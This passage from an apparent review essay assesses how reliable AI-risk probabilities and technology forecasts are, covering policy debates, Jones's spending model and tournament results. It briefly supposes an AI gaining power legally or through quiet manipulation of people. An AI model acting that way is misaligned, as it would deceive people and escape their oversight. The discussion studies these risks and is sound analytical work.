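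Discussing the diagram also revealed faults in the premises. Workshop participants thought it odd to require a trillion dollars of damage, since an AI might gain power legally or through quiet manipulation. They also noticed that the third premise allows safe and unsafe AIs to exist at the same time. The safe ones might help defend people, so anyone estimating the fourth premise has to average over very different scenarios. Some participants wanted to split the third premise in two. Participants needed no new data to find these faults, which adjusting the sliders could not have fixed.

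One commenter thought the diagram should satisfy Cowen, arguing that COVID models had equations for the spread of the virus but relied on looser judgements about how the public would respond. Nobody has an equation for whether a country's leaders will decide to build nuclear weapons either. This is a fair point about Cowen's comparison, but the diagram still lacks what he had asked Hendrycks for, which is a model of what AI companies, governments or the AIs themselves would gain from taking each step. It records only how likely experts think each step is.

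*Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a later project, AMTAIR, that aims to extract such diagrams from written arguments automatically. Carlsmith spent months working out the steps of his argument by hand. Automation could make it easier to compare many authors' premises, but it wouldn't make their probabilities better founded.

### Can such probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They claim that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI.

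Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Nobody has observed a giant asteroid hitting Earth either, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics, so estimates of AI extinction risk rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

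A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that they can estimate the probability of a rare event such as an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better if the two answer different questions, and about a hundred thousand if they answer the same ones, which is still far too many to be practical.

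They conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting AI development. In their view, a democratic state that limits people's freedom must give them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They prefer policies that suit a wide range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that such probabilities can still be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus but was giving a personal view. The most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that unreliable estimates give no reason to think the risk is low. Alexander had made this point against Cowen a year earlier in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. One person could put the risk near zero because no major invention has ever wiped out humanity, while another could put it near 100 per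 cent because more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors. Alexander himself estimated 33 per cent, and he thought anyone who called the risk remote needed an argument too.

A government that rejected every burdensome precaution because it had no reliable estimate of the risk would be acting as if the risk were low, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it is. One of their readers asked why policies should have to do well if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The same reader questioned their confidence that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Their point about burden of proof is reasonable for policies that limit people's freedom, but it is less persuasive as a reason not to fund research or inspections, which restrict people much less.

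Another reader argued that even a perfect estimate of the probability of doom wouldn't show which actions would help. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much that policy would reduce the risk, but a single probability already includes guesses about what companies and governments will do.

### Deciding how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the response to COVID as a benchmark. COVID killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened, and the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output to reduce its spread. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from COVID was. Jones doesn't claim that the COVID response was the right size.

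To estimate the amount, he starts from the value that US agencies place on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person, about $85,000. This counts only people alive today, not future generations. How much a country should spend also depends on how well the spending reduces the risk.

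In the model, a country spends a share x of its output each year for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. The risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and *a* describes how effective the spending is. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 per cent and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part, so *a* is about 6.9. The optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of output every year, or about $13,000 per person, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

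The next table gives Jones's results for risks of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. The other rows follow from the same equations.

| Risk over ten years without spending | Best annual spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 0 |
| 0.25 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 15.8 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 23.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 39.5 per cent |

When the risk rises twentyfold, from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the best level of spending rises less than fivefold. People who disagree widely about the risk could therefore still agree that a country should spend far more than it does. The best level of spending falls to zero only when the risk is below about 0.24 per cent. For this decision, people mainly need to settle whether the risk is above that threshold, which is easier to debate than an exact probability. They do disagree about this, as shown by the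 low estimates in the 2022 tournament, even though those estimates covered a much longer period.

Jones also drew all the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in a third of them. In each run, the country knows the true values and spends accordingly. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing them, so 8.1 per cent is not necessarily its best choice.

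The results depend as much on how well spending works as on the risk itself. If the risk is 1 per cent but spending a year's output would remove only a tenth of the removable part, instead of half, the best level of spending falls from 15.8 per cent of output to zero. Jones chose a very wide range for the effectiveness of spending, from no effect to removing almost all of the removable risk, because nobody has measured it. The formula also assumes that the first dollar does the most good, but safety research might achieve little until a large programme was in place, or might run out of qualified researchers long before it could use 15 per cent of a country's output.

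## How accurate quantitative and judgement-based forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check forecasts of explosive growth or an AI catastrophe against events. To compare the accuracy of quantitative and judgement-based forecasts, researchers have to use older forecasts about other technologies and a few short-range forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known.

### Whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared old forecasts with what later happened, recording nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, time horizon and kind of technology. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

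More of the events that experts predicted eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. A forecast of transformative AI has to cover both, and a fitted trend helps mainly with the timing.

This work was part of a larger project that the Tauri Group, a consultancy, carried out for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts on the project eventually took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and determined the outcomes of 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess. But the analysts could not build a model that used a forecast's attributes to predict whether it would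 be right, so knowing that a particular forecast is quantitative is of little help in predicting whether it will succeed.

The advantage of quantitative methods may also depend on which questions people use them for. Someone forecasting processor speed has decades of data and will probably fit a trend, while someone forecasting household robots has little data and will probably ask experts. If processor speed is easier to predict, trend-fitting will look better than it is. Experts can also look better than they are if they choose what to predict, because they can choose safe events.

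### Forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead

Accuracy fell steeply as the forecast horizon lengthened. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 to 39 per cent of the forecasts in Fye's study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14 per cent did at longer horizons.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a far better record. They took 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer, so the study mainly tests informed judgement. Ten senior army scientists independently scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). After Kott and Perconti settled the scientists' disagreements, the average score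 was 0.76.

Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) assesses long-range forecasts of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. Another long-range study covers 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine of them would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in 20.

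| Study | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14 per cent |
| Albright | 33 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | under 50 per cent |
| Mental health care | 30 | The development happened, or failed to, as predicted | 72 per cent |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76 per cent |

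Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent could come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a weapon predicted in 1996 for 2020 had to appear between 2013 and 2027. If the weapon was already on sale in 2005, the forecast would count as a failure under this rule, but Kott and Perconti would give it full marks.

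They were generous in other ways too. They left out predictions that were too vague to assess, and they treated statements that something was possible as predictions that it would happen. This made scoring easier but made it impossible to check whether the forecasters had been overconfident. They also didn't count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, which they consider a serious limitation. A list of AI predictions from 2015 could therefore score very well without mentioning large language models.

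Both long-range studies of technology found that some fields were much easier to forecast than others. In Kott and Perconti's study, predictions about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were right, and suggested that this was because capabilities were already rising and costs falling steadily in 1967. If so, the forecasters did well where they had a trend to follow. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI software, but less so for forecasts of economic growth, because growth also depends on robots, factories and power stations.

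### Experts and formulas on the same question

Comparing experts with models is fairer when both predict the same thing. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared their forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. It took the experts' forecasts from earlier surveys and calculated what each model's formula would have predicted in various past years.

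The formulas were versions of two simple rules. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, it falls by a fixed percentage every year.

The models forecast technology costs more accurately than the experts did. Each forecast included a range meant to contain the true cost nine times out of ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a climate research centre that took part, reports that the models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which suggests that the experts were still overconfident.

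Almost all the forecasts were too pessimistic, and for five of the six technologies the central estimates from both methods were above the true cost. Meng and colleagues think costs fell faster than past data or expert opinion implied because new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. A model's forecasts can therefore be more accurate than experts' and still fail to anticipate a change in conditions. The same changes probably affected several of the technologies, so the results amount to fewer than six independent tests. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in general.

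Forecasts of battery prices are a more extreme case. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks suggested that battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that prices fell to that level in 2024.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six simple cost formulas on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with the later data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. The results are good evidence that technologies with a long record of costs often follow regular trends. However, technologies that failed early rarely leave such a record, so the sample probably favours steady progress.

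A new technology has no trend to fit, and forecasters of transformative AI are usually in this position. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues proposed in 2024 to combine expert judgement with historical data. They asked experts questions they could judge well, about how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customised, rather than asking for future costs. They then based their cost estimates on how quickly costs had fallen for past technologies of that kind. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. AI forecasters could try something similar, though it would be harder to decide which past technologies resemble AI.

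### Simple and complex methods

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) found little evidence that complex methods forecast more accurately than simple ones. It collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers, and in 81 of them the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27 per cent larger on average.

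They define a method as simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it and explain how it works, regardless of how many variables it has. So the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, is simple only if readers can explain how it produces a date.

Most of the comparisons were between kinds of equations. Sixty-two were about extrapolating data, and only four were about judgement. In one of those four, people acted out the roles of the parties in eight conflicts, and observers used the outcomes as forecasts. These forecasts had errors 47 per cent smaller than those of experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategy. In another, people who only thought hard about the roles did little better than guessing. This gives some support to exercises in which participants play governments and AI companies, because the interaction may reveal more than one author could imagine.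 However, the test involved known parties choosing among a few decisions, while an AI scenario has neither known parties nor a short list of decisions.

Green and Armstrong call their assessment crude and say they did not find every relevant study. Researchers whose paper on neural networks was included disputed their interpretation of its results. Machine learning has also improved since 2015. Much of the review relies on a series of forecasting competitions, and methods that used machine learning won later rounds in 2018 and 2020.

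The larger problem with applying the review to AI is that many of its tests used business and economic data over periods of 18 months or less, where a forecast of no change is often hard to beat. A no-change forecast of METR's time horizons made in March 2025 would have missed all of their growth since then. The review is still a good reason to compare a complicated model of AI progress with a simple trend before trusting the model's extra parts.

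### The record on AI

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters, who had earned that name through their accuracy in earlier contests, debated the risk of extinction. They also answered shorter-range questions, and the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, scored many of these in 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI achieved by mid-2025.

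| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2 per cent | 25.0 per cent |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Average | 9.7 per cent | 24.6 per cent |

Both groups expected much slower progress. The median expert expected the olympiad gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Experts did better on these four questions, but neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions the institute could score, which also covered subjects such as climate. Accuracy on the short-range questions also had little relation to how likely people thought extinction was. The results therefore can't settle the disagreement about extinction,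 but they weaken any argument that relies on the superforecasters' general record to dismiss fast AI progress.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also given odds on the olympiad, an annual contest of six problems for secondary-school students. Christiano thought past trends were a good guide to AI progress, while Yudkowsky doubted that trends could be used to predict the events that mattered. In late 2021 they looked for a near-term question they disagreed on. After checking past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent.

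In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Eliezer Yudkowsky had considered this result more likely than Paul Christiano had, but both had thought it unlikely.

This outcome is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster. He had given the event a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano had given it 8 per cent, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If AI had failed, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1, because the two had given failure similar probabilities, 84 and 92 per cent. Even if 16 per cent were the right probability for every question of this kind, it would take nearly 70 independent questions, on average, to favour Yudkowsky by 10 to 1.

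The olympiad was also a poor test of their methods. Christiano's 8 per cent was a judgement informed by trends, not the output of an equation, and Yudkowsky's view that AI might improve abruptly did not imply a particular date for a medal. A reader could give Yudkowsky credit for this forecast and still think trends are the better guide to most questions about AI.

Formal models have not been clearly more accurate than the tournament's forecasters. Cotra's biological anchors model assumed much slower algorithmic progress than later measurements found, while *AI 2027* predicted faster measurable progress in 2025 than occurred. Because the two models erred in opposite directions, applying the same correction to every model would not help.

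### Conditions that nobody has observed

*How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that "it is difficult to learn much of value" from past forecasting exercises. Forecasters had rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline to show whether a correct forecast had been hard to make.

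Even with better records, a formula that has succeeded for decades can fail when conditions change. Wright's law and Moore's law show how this can happen. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that battery costs fall by 28 per cent with each doubling of total production, and that production grows by 60 per cent a year. Together, these figures imply that costs fall by 20 per cent a year. As long as production keeps growing at that pace, the two laws make the same forecast, and cost data cannot show which is right.

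Now suppose that annual production stops growing when a battery pack costs $100 per kilowatt-hour. Both formulas would have predicted the cost perfectly until then. Moore's law would still predict that the cost falls by 20 per cent a year, to $11 after ten years, whereas Wright's law would predict a slower fall, to $48, because each further doubling of total production takes longer.

*The structure of technological learning* finds the same problem in cost forecasts for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. Different reasonable assumptions about how experience spreads between regions and designs lead to quite different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. The paper recommends examining a model's structure as carefully as its parameters.

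A software intelligence explosion would change the conditions for forecasting, because research labour would multiply while the number of chips stayed fixed. A formula might have predicted software progress correctly every year since 2015 even if it overestimated the effect of research labour and underestimated the effect of extra chips. Expert judgement has no track record under these conditions either.

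Even a forecast with a long record of accuracy can mislead if people act on it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the chip industry used Moore's law as a shared plan, and that Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its accuracy partly reflects companies' efforts to keep up with it. A popular trend in AI could attract investment in the same way, but investment can't sustain the trend past obstacles that money doesn't remove.

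Their review for RAND also explains why long-range AI forecasts are hard to check. AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecast of its arrival date has yet come true. Someone with an excellent record on next year's test scores may still be poor at predicting AGI. AI researchers know the technology but are not trained forecasters, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and no evidence shows whose opinion should count for more. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions, or from predictions that had already failed.

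The language models that drafted most of the review sometimes cited papers that did not exist or overstated a source's certainty. The human authors report that they checked every reference.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should use AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around a single date. They recommend preparing for the early arrival of AGI as defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. They also suggest choosing in advance what evidence would change the plan. For example, governments should revisit any plan that assumes slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research.

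This advice suits the evidence because it does not require knowing which forecasting method is best. It also uses quantitative forecasts for something they do fairly well, tracking measurable trends over a few years. But probabilities still matter, because a government has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for and how much of its budget to spend on each.
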